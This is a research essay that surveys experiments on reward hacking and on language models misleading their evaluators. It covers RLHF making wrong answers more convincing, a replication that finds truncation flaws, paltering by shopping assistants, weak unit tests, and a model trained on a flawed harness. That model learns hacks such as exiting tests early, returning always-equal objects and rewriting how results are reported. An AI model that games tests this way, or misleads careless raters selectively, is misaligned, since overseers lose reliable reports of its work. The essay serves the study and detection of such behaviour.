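Even without further training, selection can produce what looks like a positive result. Training rewards models for doing what their prompts ask, and a prompt that describes the grader's preferences closely resembles a request. A policy might also treat the new tests as part of the task description, as a careful programmer would. When Højmark and colleagues measure reward-seeking, they avoid stating the grader's preferences in the prompt because they worry that a capable model would doubt an implausible claim about the grader or recognise the claim as a test. They instead use synthetic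 document finetuning, which trains the model on invented documents that treat the claim as true.

Changing the belief this way leaves another problem, which Højmark and colleagues call belief transfer. A model that comes to believe its grader prefers one style of code may conclude that users prefer it too, and adopt it to please them. The researchers therefore teach the model that the grader and the users want opposite things. They also keep descriptions of how AI models behave out of the documents, since the model might imitate that behavior.

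### Intent and the guaranteed outcome

The changed-evaluator test is closely related to the definition of intent in Ward and colleagues' *Honesty Is the Best Policy*. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) restates that definition informally: an agent intends to cause an outcome if it would be willing to switch to another policy were that outcome guaranteed to happen anyway.

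Their example is a war game. A defender is strong 90 per cent of the time and weak otherwise, and only the defender knows which. The defender chooses whether to hold its ground or retreat. The attacker sees this choice and wants to attack only a weak defender. The defender gains 2 from avoiding an attack and 1 from doing what suits its type, which for a weak defender means retreating. Because most defenders are strong, the attacker does best to leave alone any defender that holds its ground.

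| Weak defender's choice | Worth if the attacker responds to the choice | Worth if the attacker will never attack |
|---|---|---|
| Hold its ground | 2 | 2 |
| Retreat | 1 | 3 |

A weak defender therefore bluffs. If it knew that no attack would come, it would retreat, so it intends the bluff to prevent an attack. A defender that simply liked standing its ground would stay even then, and would have no such intention. For the bluff to count as deception, the attacker must also hold a false belief that the defender doesn't share.

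Applying the criterion to a language model means asking whether it would still give a misleading answer if the rater's approval were guaranteed. This is the changed-evaluator test with a new evaluator that accepts everything. A model that invents quotations to win approval would then have no reason to invent them, whereas a model that does so out of habit would continue.

The test's result depends on what is allowed to change in response. In a formal game, "would switch" means that another policy would do at least as well in the altered game. The software assistant from the last section meets that criterion if we treat its reward as what it wants. With the rater's approval guaranteed, hiding errors would earn no extra reward, so optimisation would no longer favour it. Yet the policy holds no information about the rater, so the intent belongs to the policy together with the process that optimised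 it. To learn what a trained model represents, we have to keep its weights fixed and test whether its answers change.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines the intention behind an action in terms of the agent's reasons for choosing it, and uses this definition to infer language models' intentions from their behaviour. These inferences face the same problem as the changed-evaluator test, because a model may respond to an altered situation out of a habit it learned in training for that kind of situation.

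### Misleading only the evaluators who will miss it

Situationally aware reward hacking should be selective, so the same model would mislead a hurried rater but answer the same question truthfully for a careful one.

Selection can produce this pattern if anything in the question indicates which kind of rater will read the answer. Take the policy from the last section, which answers questions about a document it has not seen and sometimes adds an invented quotation. Suppose half the questions are labelled "quick check" and go to raters who accept 40 per cent of bare answers and 80 per cent of answers with quotations. The other half are labelled "full review" and go to raters who look the quotations up, and accept 40 per cent of bare answers but only 10 per cent of answers with quotations. Selection then favours invented quotations on "quick check" questions and bare answers on "full review"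 questions.

| | Answers with an invented quotation, quick check | Answers with an invented quotation, full review |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 20% | 20% |
| After one round | 33% | 6% |
| After two rounds | 50% | 1.5% |
| After three rounds | 67% | 0.4% |

After three rounds, the policy has learned only one habit for each label, though it looks as if it knows which raters check quotations. Ngo and colleagues mention a similar case as a precursor of situationally-aware reward hacking. In that case, digital organisms (small programs that copy themselves and evolve) came to stop their unwanted behaviour during evaluation and resume it afterwards. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), a post by Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya on OpenAI's alignment research blog, calls reasoning about oversight a prerequisite for getting round safeguards, but the organisms suggest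 that a policy can sometimes get round them without it.

A policy can also look selective without any label. Training removes the errors that evaluators catch, so the remaining errors are mostly ones they miss, and a researcher who collected them might think that the policy had chosen when to make them. To rule this out, the researcher has to ask the model the same question with each kind of rater. If the model answers correctly for the careful rater, its wrong answer for the hurried one wasn't simply due to a lack of knowledge.

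A researcher can test whether a policy relies on labels by separating them from the raters they used to mark, for example by stating in a "quick check" question that a specialist will verify every quotation. A policy that relies on the label will still invent a quotation. The distinction between relying on labels and representing the evaluator is less clear if training included very many kinds of evaluator. A policy that combines hundreds of clues well enough to predict what an unfamiliar evaluator will accept has a representation of evaluators, even if it learned the clues one at a time.

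### Exploiting a flaw that training never rewarded

The sampling argument suggests a more direct test, which is to see whether a policy exploits a completely new flaw. If selection can reinforce only what the policy has already produced, a policy that does this must have found the flaw by some means other than selection. The motives in the behavioural selection model also predict different behaviour here. According to the follow-up post, a competent reward-seeker has reason to find creative ways of getting reward, whereas a kludge is unlikely to pursue strategies very different from those that training rewarded.

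But habits generalise, so a policy that has learned to return the expected values for tests written in Python will probably do the same in another programming language, even though training never rewarded that exact program. The broader the habit, the more new flaws it will cover, and a habit of making the checker report success would cover most of them. It is hard to say whether a policy with that habit has a representation of its evaluator or only a very general way of writing. The policy could also have copied the exploit from its pretraining text, or found it by chance if researchers sampled enough outputs.

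Comparing the policy's behaviour under two evaluators that differ only in the flaw would help. Suppose a test suite compares only the first hundred characters of a program's output, and the policy can read the suite. If 5 per cent of the policy's programs produce correct output up to that point and rubbish afterwards, and the rate is the same with a suite that compares everything, the policy has a habit that does not depend on the flaw. If the rate falls to nearly zero with the full comparison, the policy is probably using what it has read about the suite. This counts as evaluator prediction even if the policy worked out the flaw on the spot. Only a developer with complete training records can determine whether the flaw was new to the policy.

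### Removing the representation

The remaining test examines the model's internal activations. Researchers can train a probe, a simple classifier, to predict from these activations whether an evaluator will accept an answer. They can then remove the pattern the probe relies on, or push the activations in the opposite direction (steering), and see whether the model gives misleading answers less often. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic has steered its model Claude Fable 5 against its representation of a grader.

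The probe may have detected something else that correlates with acceptance. If raters accepted 95 per cent of the confident answers in a dataset and rejected 95 per cent of the hesitant ones, a probe that detected only confidence would predict their verdicts with 95 per cent accuracy. Removing that pattern would make the model's wrong answers less confident and therefore less convincing, even if the model had only learned a confident style. Researchers can guard against this by using answers for which confidence, correctness and acceptance do not go together, but they need reliable labels for correctness. If the labels come from the raters, they include the raters' mistakes, and a probe for correctness may be another human simulator.

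Removing almost any pattern from a model can make it worse at everything, so a drop in successful deceptions might only reflect poorer writing. Removing an unrelated pattern of similar size shows how much of the drop comes from general damage. If the removal doesn't reduce deception, the result is also hard to interpret, because the model may hold the same information in several places.

A policy may need a representation of its evaluator to discover an exploit, but not to keep using the exploit once it has learned it. In that case, removing the representation from the trained model would not stop the exploit, even though the exploit might never have appeared without it. To test this, researchers would have to suppress the representation throughout training and see whether the policy still found the exploit.

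## Experiments with human raters, and an attempt to repeat them

Unlike the tests in the last section, the best-known experiment with human raters neither changed a model's evaluator nor altered its activations. Wen and colleagues trained language models with RLHF, asked people to judge answers from before and after the training, and counted the wrong answers the raters accepted. They wanted to show that ordinary training can make errors more convincing without anyone intending it, which they call U-Sophistry (the U stands for "unintended"). They were less concerned with what the models represented about the raters, but some of their findings bear on that, as does a flaw in the training code that another group later discovered.

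### The models and the raters

The reading task uses QuALITY, a dataset of multiple-choice questions about long passages. Wen and colleagues kept two options for each question, the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one, and had the model choose one and write an argument for it. They started with Llama 2 7B, a small open model from Meta, and taught it the format by training it to imitate 531 answers with arguments.

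They then trained it in two separate runs, each against a different reward model. The *task-specific* reward model learned from people who judged arguments about such questions without a time limit. The *general* reward model learned from 38,716 Chatbot Arena comparisons.

For the programming task, Wen and colleagues started with DeepSeek-Coder 7B and took problems from APPS, a benchmark of programming puzzles. They rewarded the model when its program passed the two simplest tests for a problem, and counted a test as simple if many of the starting model's programs passed it.

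Wen and colleagues hired 45 people to judge the reading answers and 20 to judge the programs. They kept 35 and 10, dropping people who did badly in a practice round, agreed with every argument or seemed to be pasting in verdicts from ChatGPT. The reading raters were mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, and the programming raters studied computer science or electronic engineering. The reading raters had three minutes per question and could see the passage. The programming raters had ten minutes and could run the code. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts, did not know which version of the model had produced an answer, and never judged the same question twice.

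### More approval for the same accuracy

| | Reading, general reward model | Reading, task-specific reward model | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in human approval | 9.4 points | 6.0 points | 14.3 points |
| Raters' verdicts that were wrong | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positive rate | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
| Raters who made more errors after RLHF | 76% | 71% | 90% |

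Correctness barely improved in any of the three set-ups, so nearly all of the extra approval went to wrong answers. After the AI model was trained against the task-specific reward model, the raters were wrong 58.5 per cent of the time about questions with two possible answers, which is worse than the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

The reading results are easier to interpret than the programming results because each reading question has only two options. The false positive rate covers only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so both must have chosen the same wrong option, and any difference in the raters' verdicts must come from the argument. In the programming task, two wrong programs can be wrong in different ways, and one may be much closer to correct.

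The raters don't seem to have become careless. Readers used their full three minutes for both versions. Programmers spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds versus 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. Most raters made more errors after RLHF, so the result didn't come from a few gullible people. The samples are small, though. Each false positive rate rests on about a hundred questions, and with only ten programming raters, the increase in errors per rater just reached statistical significance (p = 0.049, versus 0.003 for both reading experiments).

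Wen and colleagues also ran a control that rewarded the model only for a correct answer, or for a program that passed every test in the dataset. Raters judged 160 of the 250 questions again. Correctness improved, and the false positive rate rose far less than it had with the imperfect signals. In the reading task this was partly because the arguments were poor, so raters often chose "not sure", which Wen and colleagues count as rejection. In the programming task the raters became more confident and better calibrated.

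Both trained policies, including the control, came from the same starting model, with whatever it had learned in pretraining about how people read and check things. Only training on an imitation of human approval made the model's errors much harder for people to catch. So any such knowledge didn't produce the effect by itself. Training must have either rewarded the model for using that knowledge or rewarded convincing habits directly, without the knowledge playing any part.

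### How the arguments changed

Wen and colleagues read the raters' written explanations to find out why the trained model's arguments convinced them. Both models invented evidence for their answers, but the starting model's was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical, while the trained model's supported the point. On one question about open-access publishing, the starting model argued for the wrong answer in general terms. The trained model argued for the same answer with what looked like quotations from the passage, full of figures for economic benefits in Britain and the United States. The rater cited these figures as the reason for agreeing.

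The trained model also argued consistently for the option it chose, whereas a rater had caught the starting model arguing for one option in detail and then giving reasons for the other. The trained model's fallacies were harder to see, too. When asked how hybrid open-access journals differ from full ones, the starting model described hybrids as a mixture of two kinds of open access, and a rater noticed that this didn't state a difference. The trained model gave the same wrong answer through a chain of plausible steps, one of which didn't follow.

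None of these changes requires the policy to model the reader. Relevance, consistency and specific detail are features of good writing, and rewarding them would be right if the policy also knew the answer. The changes look like the second of the four states from the first section, in which a policy absorbs the features that go with approval. They also match the theoretical example of a policy that drifts towards invented quotations because it has no other way to raise its score. The starting model was already inventing evidence, so training only had to favour the better inventions.

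### Passing tests that training never showed

The closest thing to evidence of prediction comes from the tests that raters wrote themselves. Wrong programs from the trained model could pass all three to five of a rater's tests, while wrong programs from the starting model typically failed the first. The trained model had never seen these tests. In one example, its wrong program passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8 per cent of the tests in the dataset. The starting model's wrong program passed 58.3 per cent of the dataset's tests, but was so clearly laid out that a reader could easily find the faulty function.

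Wen and colleagues conclude that models "may learn to predict and hack the human-written unit tests". If "predict" means that the policy holds information about what raters will test, this would be the third state, evaluator prediction. But a simpler explanation is that simple tests resemble one another, so a program that handles small inputs correctly will pass almost any test that uses small inputs, whoever wrote it.

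An example with invented numbers shows how large this effect can be. Suppose that 30 per cent of wrong programs handle small inputs well and fail only on large or unusual ones, and the other 70 per cent are faulty throughout. The first kind passes any given simple test 95 per cent of the time, and the second kind 40 per cent. Training keeps programs in proportion to how often they pass two simple tests. A rater then writes four different simple tests.

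| | Wrong programs that handle small inputs | Wrong programs that pass all four of the rater's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 30% | 26% |
| After one round | 71% | 58% |
| After two rounds | 93% | 76% |

The selection does not use the rater's tests, yet the share of wrong programs that pass them nearly triples. The increase comes from the covariance term in the theory section, since most wrong programs that satisfy the training signal also satisfy the rater.

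The two sets of tests resembled each other because Wen and colleagues had watched raters at work in the pilot study and designed the reward to imitate them. The researchers thus built information about what raters check into the training signal, and the policy only had to respond to that signal.

Selection would produce the low score on the dataset's tests in the example above, because a policy that earns its whole reward on easy inputs gets no extra reward for handling the hard ones correctly. The score might also suggest that the trained model had given up on whatever raters would not check. A better comparison would use tests from the dataset that are as easy as the raters' tests but that no rater wrote. If the trained model's wrong programs passed the raters' tests more often than these, that would point towards prediction of raters in particular. Wen and colleagues don't report such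 a comparison, and without one selection seems clearly preferable as the simpler explanation.

The trained model's programs were also harder to read. Its wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more branching paths, so raters gave up on following the logic and relied on tests, which the programs passed. This is harder to explain by selection on the two tests, because an automatic test does not reward confusing a reader. A policy with a model of its human readers might have reason to confuse them, but no person read its programs during training, so it could not have learned from reward that this worked. The difficulty is more likely a side effect of training. Patching a program to pass particular cases tends to add branches, and a limit on output length may have discouraged helper functions.

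The trained model also made fewer of the mistakes that raters look for first, such as reading past the end of a list. Selection offers a simple explanation, since a program that crashes this way will often also fail a simple test.

### Why the failed probe settles little

Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the trained model's wrong programs from its internal activations. They adapted a probe that researchers at Anthropic had used on a "sleeper agent", a model trained to write flawed programs whenever a certain trigger appears in the prompt. The original method records the model's activations when it answers "yes" and when it answers "no" after being asked whether it is a helpful AI, and uses the difference between the two as a detector.

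On the sleeper agent, the method scored 99.3 per cent on AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen bad output above a randomly chosen good one. Guessing scores 50 per cent. Wen and colleagues replaced the simple difference with a small neural network, tried many settings and reported the best result. On the model they had trained with RLHF, that result was not much better than guessing.

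They reasonably conclude that a method which catches deliberately planted misbehaviour may miss misbehaviour that arises by accident. But the result doesn't show that the model had no information about its raters, because the probe only had to separate right programs from wrong ones. Raters accept both right programs and convincing wrong ones, so even a perfect prediction of what they accept would be the same for both and wouldn't help the probe tell them apart.

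The probe's failure also doesn't show that the model believed its wrong programs were right, though it may well have. The starting model solved only about a third of the problems, and a model that weak often can't tell that a program will fail on large inputs. But a probe built on a question about helpfulness could also miss information about correctness in the activations. A sleeper agent switches between two kinds of behaviour in response to a trigger, which probably leaves a large and general trace in its activations. The RLHF model had no such switch and wrote all its programs, right and wrong, in the same way.

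The failed probe is therefore compatible with all four states. To learn what, if anything, the model represented about the raters, Wen and colleagues would have needed a probe of the kind described in the last section, trained on the raters' verdicts. Researchers later trained probes to look for information about the evaluator on coding tasks, and found some.

### The attempt to repeat the reading experiment

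Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, set out to extend the work by using its published code to study feedback from AI systems instead of people. They began by rerunning the reading task with the general reward model. At first the results were as expected, with reward rising during training and accuracy falling slightly.

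Chandna and colleagues then found that in each run the trained policy had given the same letter, either "A" or "B", for about 98 per cent of the questions. The starting model that Wen and colleagues had released already answered "B" 88.5 per cent of the time. Chandna and colleagues say the original team had not known this.

Chandna and colleagues traced the problem to a few lines of code that cut off each story after 482 tokens. The stories average about 5,000 tokens and Llama 2 can take in only 4,096 at once, so some cutting was unavoidable, but the code kept only about an eighth of what the model could have read. They gave GPT-4o each full story, the shortened version and the question, and asked whether the shortened version was enough to settle the answer. GPT-4o judged that it wasn't for 86 to 88 per cent of the questions. It answered more than nine in ten questions correctly from the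 full stories, so it was probably a competent judge.

The reward models received even less: the question, the two options and the policy's argument, but no part of the story. They therefore could not check whether a quotation in the argument came from the passage. An appendix to the paper lists the inputs used at each stage of training, and the list for the task-specific reward model doesn't include the story, so Chandna and colleagues are not quite fair in objecting that the paper never mentions this. But a reader could easily miss the entry, and it doesn't show how severely the code cut the stories given to the policy.

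Chandna and colleagues then fixed the set-up. They gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model, which meant switching to Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model that accepts much longer texts. They asked the policy to reason before answering instead of afterwards, and rewrote the reward model's instructions to resemble those of an earlier study of AI debate, in which a checker marks each quotation as genuine or not. With these changes, the policy's accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52 to about 50.

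### What the repair does and does not explain

The repair changed several things at once, so Chandna and colleagues ran an ablation, putting back one suspected cause at a time. They kept the new model and instructions but returned to truncated stories and a reward model that was given no story text. Accuracy fell back to roughly chance, as expected. But the pattern they call reward hacking, in which the reward rises while accuracy falls, did not return.

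This doesn't fit well with their summary, which attributes the reward hacking entirely to the missing text, because in the ablation the hacking disappeared while the text was still missing. The newer model or the new instructions must have removed it, but they didn't test these separately. They seem right to argue that the original result is fragile either way, since a change of model or a modest change of wording made it disappear.

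Their definition of reward hacking also leaves out what Wen and colleagues measured, the false positive rate, which can rise without accuracy falling, as it did in the theory section's document example. So the ablation shows that accuracy did not decline in the new set-up, but it does not show that the arguments stopped becoming more convincing. Someone would have to show the arguments to raters to find out.

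Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study or retrain with the task-specific reward model, though they expect that model to have the same problems because it never saw the stories. They did not rerun the programming training either, but they measured how much text the training code cut off and tested the released starting model, which solved 35 per cent of problems. About a third of the problem descriptions were too long for the policy's input, and its programs were limited to 384 tokens. They suggest that this limit may have pushed the policy towards dense, unreadable code, but say they would be surprised if these faults explained most of the programming result.

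The researchers attribute these gaps partly to the computing required. Each run with full stories took eight high-end graphics processors about three days, and the team could do only one run at a time.

The repaired experiment also does not show that false positives stop rising when everyone can read the story. A policy can become more accurate while its remaining errors become harder to catch, as in the theory section's first example. At 72 per cent accuracy, 28 answers in every hundred are still wrong, and nobody has checked how convincing they are. Chandna and colleagues do not claim otherwise. They accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead and consider the risk plausible for future models, but they dispute that this experiment shows much about how often models mislead people in standard training.

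### The reply

Wen and colleagues' reply appears in an earlier version of the re-analysis, which Chandna and colleagues posted on the forum LessWrong in December 2025. Wen and colleagues describe their trained policies as model organisms, a term borrowed from biology for systems that researchers build with a particular fault in order to study it, so they see the reward models' flaws as part of the design. They had not instructed the policy to deceive anyone, trained it on examples of deception or explicitly rewarded deception. They also consider the effect on human raters unintended because fooling a reward model is quite different from fooling a person.

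They defend the details as realistic. Hiding the story from the reward model simulated human raters who don't have time to read a long document. Popular training software commonly cuts long inputs, and although the largest laboratories can avoid this, many smaller companies can't. They add that intention is a matter of degree, and that it is useful to learn how such training details affect whether people are misled.

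The point about the reward model is fairly persuasive, since the raters had no time to read the whole passage either. Chandna and colleagues answer that the judges in the earlier studies had help that this reward model lacked, such as an opponent arguing the other side or a tool that verified quotations. But plenty of real evaluators, including visitors to Chatbot Arena, have no such help.

But the argument doesn't extend to the policy. A rater's lack of time is no reason to hide the document from the model that has to answer the question. Some developers may truncate inputs this badly by accident, but few would keep doing so if they noticed that the model was answering "B" nine times out of ten. The paper also presents its method as a standard RLHF pipeline, in contrast to studies that build in bad behaviour on purpose. Calling the policies model organisms afterwards gives up much of that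 contrast.

### What a policy can know without the evidence

The flaw makes the reading task weaker evidence about ordinary RLHF but more informative about whether a model needs knowledge to mislead.

For most of the questions, the policy could not have known that its answer was wrong. The part of the story it saw wasn't enough to determine the answer, and accuracy near 50 per cent suggests that it wasn't getting the answer from anywhere else, such as a memory of the story from pretraining. Yet training with the general reward model raised the share of its wrong answers that raters accepted from 46.7 to 70.2 per cent. So a model can become much better at getting people to accept its errors without being able to tell which of its answers are errors. By the definition of intentional deception in the first section, most of these answers were not lies. The policy could have held information that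 it was guessing and still presented its guesses as findings, which would be a different sort of dishonesty, but neither team measured this.

The result is weaker evidence about what the policy knows about raters. A policy that can't tell right from wrong answers might still predict what a reader will find persuasive, much as a salesman can learn what customers like to hear without knowing the product. Selection is enough to explain the result, but the experiment doesn't rule out that a representation of the raters also contributed.

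The shortened story did contain the answer for 12 to 14 per cent of the questions. Comparing the raters' verdicts on these questions with their verdicts on the rest would give some idea of whether having the evidence changes how the policy misleads. This would need no new training, but the sample would be very small.

In the programming task, the policy saw the whole problem about two times in three and could in principle have worked out that a program would fail, so its knowledge could have mattered more there. But that task had only ten raters, and the finding that seemed to show prediction there has a simpler explanation.

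### When the model has the evidence and its evaluator does not

The experiments so far leave out an important case, in which the model knows something its evaluator can't check. In the original reading task, neither the policy nor the evaluator that trained it could see enough of the evidence, and in the repaired version both could see all of it. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied the missing case in *Machine Bullshit*.

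| | Evaluator in training has the evidence | Evaluator in training lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Policy has the evidence | Chandna and colleagues, after the repair: accuracy rises from 49% to 72% | Liang and colleagues: false claims become common |
| Policy mostly lacks it | | Wen and colleagues' reading task: accuracy stays near 50%, false positives rise |

The title comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who distinguished liars, who care what the truth is and say something else, from bullshitters, who don't care what the truth is. Liang and colleagues tested language models in the role of a shopping assistant. The customer sees three products and their prices, and asks about one feature. The assistant also has a list of each product's features. The researchers varied this list so that the cheapest product had the feature, lacked it, or had no entry for it. They ran 3,600 such scenarios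 on models from before and after RLHF. These are the results for Llama 3 8B.

| The assistant's list for the product | Claims it has the feature, before RLHF | Claims it has the feature, after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No entry | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Llama 2 7B changed in much the same way. In one example, a customer wanted a television with an OLED screen, and the list of three televisions didn't give the screen type for two of them. Before RLHF, the assistant told the customer so. Afterwards, it suggested that these two "could potentially" offer deeper blacks and more vivid colours, which are the selling points of OLED, without ever claiming that they had OLED screens.

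Liang and colleagues class this answer as empty rhetoric, meaning fluent text that gives the customer nothing to act on. They count it separately from paltering, which is using literally true statements to create a false impression, such as praising an investment fund's past returns without mentioning its high risks. Paltering became much more common after RLHF, and they estimate that each instance did nearly twice as much damage to customers' choices as before. An evaluator who rewards hopeful answers and penalises the plain falsehoods they catch would select for paltering whether or not the model intended to mislead, even though people tend to see cunning in stopping just short of a lie.

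The trained models came from *RLHS* (2025), an earlier paper by much the same team. In that paper, evaluators' satisfaction with the assistant rose during training while the real benefit to customers fell. When the researchers let evaluators see a simulation of what happened after the purchase before rating the assistant, the trained assistant admitted when a product lacked a feature. This gave evaluators evidence, as the repair of the reading task did, and the false claims mostly went away.

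### Whether the model still had the truth

To find out whether RLHF had confused the models or only changed what they told customers, Liang and colleagues measured what they call internal belief. They put the question about the feature to the model again as a multiple-choice question, and took the probability that the model gave to each answer as its belief, p. They then compared p with the model's claim to the customer, y, which is 1 if it said the product had the feature and 0 if not. Their Bullshit Index is

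BI = 1 − |r|

where r is the correlation between p and y. If the claims always follow the beliefs, r is close to 1 and the index is close to 0. A model that always claimed the opposite of what it believed would have an r close to −1 and an index close to 0 as well, since a systematic liar is not indifferent to the truth. An index close to 1 means that the claims have little to do with the beliefs.

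RLHF raised the index by 0.285. The change was greatest when the models thought a feature was unlikely, because after training they often claimed it was present anyway. Liang and colleagues conclude that training mostly left the models' grasp of the facts unchanged but weakened its connection to what they said.

This seems right for the shopping task, where the model only had to read the fact from a list in the prompt to count as believing it. But the measure of belief is an answer that the model gives, in a format that the training had little reason to change, and not a direct measurement of its internal state. The index also can't distinguish indifference to the truth from habit. A model that had learned to answer "yes, it has that" to nearly every customer would score close to 1, whatever was going on inside it.

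Llama 3 8B's answers also still depended partly on the facts after RLHF. The model denied that a product had the feature in 25.8 per cent of cases where the list ruled it out, against 5.8 per cent where the list had no entry. The odds of a false claim rose about 21-fold where there was no entry, compared with 16-fold where the list contradicted the claim. So having the truth held these models back a little, which fits the reading task, where a policy without the evidence had nothing to hold it back.

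The shopping experiment doesn't measure whether the assistant used any information about the customer. The assistant didn't have to infer what its evaluator couldn't check, because the prompt described the list of features as unavailable to customers. Its false claims could have depended on that line, or it could have ignored the line and learned to give welcome answers. Telling the assistant instead that customers can see the list too, without any further training, would help distinguish these explanations.

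## Experiments that reward models for passing weak unit tests

Unlike the shopping experiment, coding experiments can leave a model to find its evaluator's weak points by itself. Researchers can also check whether a program works by running it against a fuller set of tests than the tests used to set the reward.

### How often weak tests reward wrong programs

Rajan first reported that the tests for 14 of 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks accepted a deliberately wrong patch. A later version of the audit compares every passing patch with the correct one and excludes three of these tasks, because their only passing patches were copies of the correct fix. This leaves 11 tasks, or 22.4 per cent of the 49.

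The figure depends heavily on which model looks for the wrong patches. Claude Sonnet 5.5, a newer model than the one in the first audit, found wrong patches for 57.8 per cent of the tasks on average over three attempts. But Rajan showed it the first 30 lines of the correct fix, which a model in training would not see, and without them its rate fell to 32 per cent. Rajan also counts a patch as wrong if it behaves differently from the correct one on any input tried, and some of these patches may be reasonable alternatives. Counting only differences on cases that the task description mentions, the rate without the 30 lines is about 10 per cent.

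These rates describe what the tests would accept. Rajan also checked three public collections of patches for training coding agents, in which every patch had passed its task's tests.

| Collection | Patches checked | Judged to be wrong fixes |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-smith | 873 | 6.9% |
| R2E-Gym | 485 | 5.4% |
| Open-SWE-Traces | 384 | 2.3% |

Language models made all of these judgements. For SWE-smith, the rate is 6.4 per cent if two reviews must agree that a patch is wrong and 10.5 per cent if one is enough. The first two rows leave out patches identical to the correct fix, so the share of wrong patches among all rewarded patches is slightly lower.

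One of the SWE-smith patches recognised the tests' random seeds and returned answers from a stored table, so whatever wrote it had information about the tests. But of the nine wrong patches in Open-SWE-Traces, seven were incomplete fixes or broke something else, and the other two were for tasks whose tests didn't check the reported problem. An agent can write such patches without knowing anything about its tests, so selection alone could account for all nine.

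Developers could add a language model as a second judge to catch what the tests miss, but such judges miss a lot too. Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026), in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, assembled 517 artificial coding sessions, about half of them containing reward hacks, and had engineers check them. On a measure that penalises both missed hacks and false alarms, the best model they tried, GPT-5.2, scored 63 per cent when it could compare several sessions and 45 per cent when it saw them one at a time.

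### A model that has to find the flaws itself

Beigi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, an open coding model from Alibaba, on about 3,200 competition problems. The reward was the share of tests that a program passed in a deliberately flawed test harness, the software that runs the tests and reports the results. A program could earn full marks without solving the problem by ending the test run early in a way that looked like success, returning an object that counts as equal to anything, or adding a file that changed how the harness reported results. The model saw only the problem statement, which mentioned neither the flaws nor the tests.

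A complete test harness, which did not affect the reward, measured whether the programs worked. Beigi and colleagues count a program as a hack if it scores at least 80 per cent on the flawed harness and below 10 per cent on the complete one. This failure is cruder than the one in Wen and colleagues' programming task, where programs did have to pass two easy tests.

Throughout training, the researchers tracked the model's ability to judge correctness, predict acceptance and reason about exploits. Two other language models read the model's reasoning as it solved problems and scored it for signs of each ability. The researchers also asked the model directly about a fixed set of finished solutions, some of them hacks, and the same two language models scored its answers from 0 to 5. They also looked for each ability in the model's activations, recorded after it had read a question and before it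 answered.

| | Training step, direct questions | Training step, activations |
|---|---|---|
| Judging correctness | 27 | 22 |
| Predicting acceptance | 47 | 43 |
| Reasoning about exploits | 103 | 96 |
| Sustained hacking | 164 | |

For the direct questions, an ability counts as present once its score passes 0.25. Hacking counts as sustained once at least 25 per cent of the model's programs are hacks at two evaluations in a row. That share eventually levelled off at about 65 per cent. The pass rate on the complete harness peaked at 49 per cent around step 100 and then fell to 12 per cent, while the pass rate on the flawed harness rose to 86 per cent.

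Beigi and colleagues conclude that training on a flawed reward teaches a model about its evaluator before the model starts to exploit it regularly. If they are right, this would be the clearest case so far of a model learning to predict its evaluator without anyone supplying that ability. However, there could be other reasons why the learning appears before the regular exploitation.

### What the early scores measure

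The scorers are told to grade answers to the direct questions on how clear and specific they are, and they don't check whether the answers are right. A model that confidently explains why a hack solves the problem can therefore get a high score for judging correctness. This seems to have happened. The model supposedly became able to judge correctness at step 27, but at step 40, in its reasoning, it treated 82 per cent of a fixed set of hacks as correct solutions and acknowledged that the output was wrong for only 11 per cent. By step 200 the figures were 14 and 74 per cent. The model became ready to give clear verdicts at step 27, but its verdicts on hacks became accurate much later.

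The questions also give the model much of the idea they are meant to detect. One is whether "a limited proxy evaluator, such as an incomplete test harness" would accept the solution, and what it might miss. Another is whether the solution could pass such an evaluator while failing the task. A model that never considered its tests while writing programs might still answer well by working out their weaknesses when asked.

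Beigi and colleagues found that nearly a third of the exploit reasoning the model gave under direct questioning was absent from its chain of thought. They take this as a sign that written reasoning understates what the model has worked out. It could equally mean that the model works some of it out only when questioned.

The threshold for hacking causes a different problem, because a model can hack many times before its hacking rate reaches 25 per cent. In the sorting example from the first section, the model is already using its trick at step 40, about 60 steps before it supposedly could reason about exploits. Suppose that training samples 1,000 programs in each step, and that one in a hundred is a hack from step 40 onwards. By step 103 the model would have earned reward for about 630 hacks, though its hacking rate would still be far below the threshold. A model repeatedly rewarded for writing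 a trick will probably also get better at describing it. So a small amount of hacking may have produced the ability to reason about exploits, which then rose alongside further hacking.

The model's reasoning at step 40 fits this account, since it justified its first hacks as legitimate. This suggests that its passing test results were misleading before it knew they were, and that it learned this while training was making the exploit more common.

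### Forecasting hacking from checkpoints that look clean

For forecasting, Beigi and colleagues combine the three abilities into one score, the share of known hacks for which the model's answers score at least 4 out of 5 on all three questions. To score 4 on exploit reasoning, an answer has to name a specific way for the program to pass the tests while failing the task, which is hard for a model that thinks the program is correct.

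The combined score passed 0.35 around step 124, about 40 steps before sustained hacking began. The researchers then sorted 200 checkpoints from before the onset by how much the model was hacking and by its combined score, and recorded how much it was hacking 20 steps later.

| Hacking now | Hacking 20 steps later, low score | Middle score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | 5% | 18% | 37% |
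| In between | 12% | 31% | 56% |
| 15–30% | 25% | 48% | 63% |

A developer who looked only at behaviour would mistakenly worry more about a checkpoint with 20 per cent hacking and a low score than about one with 3 per cent hacking and a high score.

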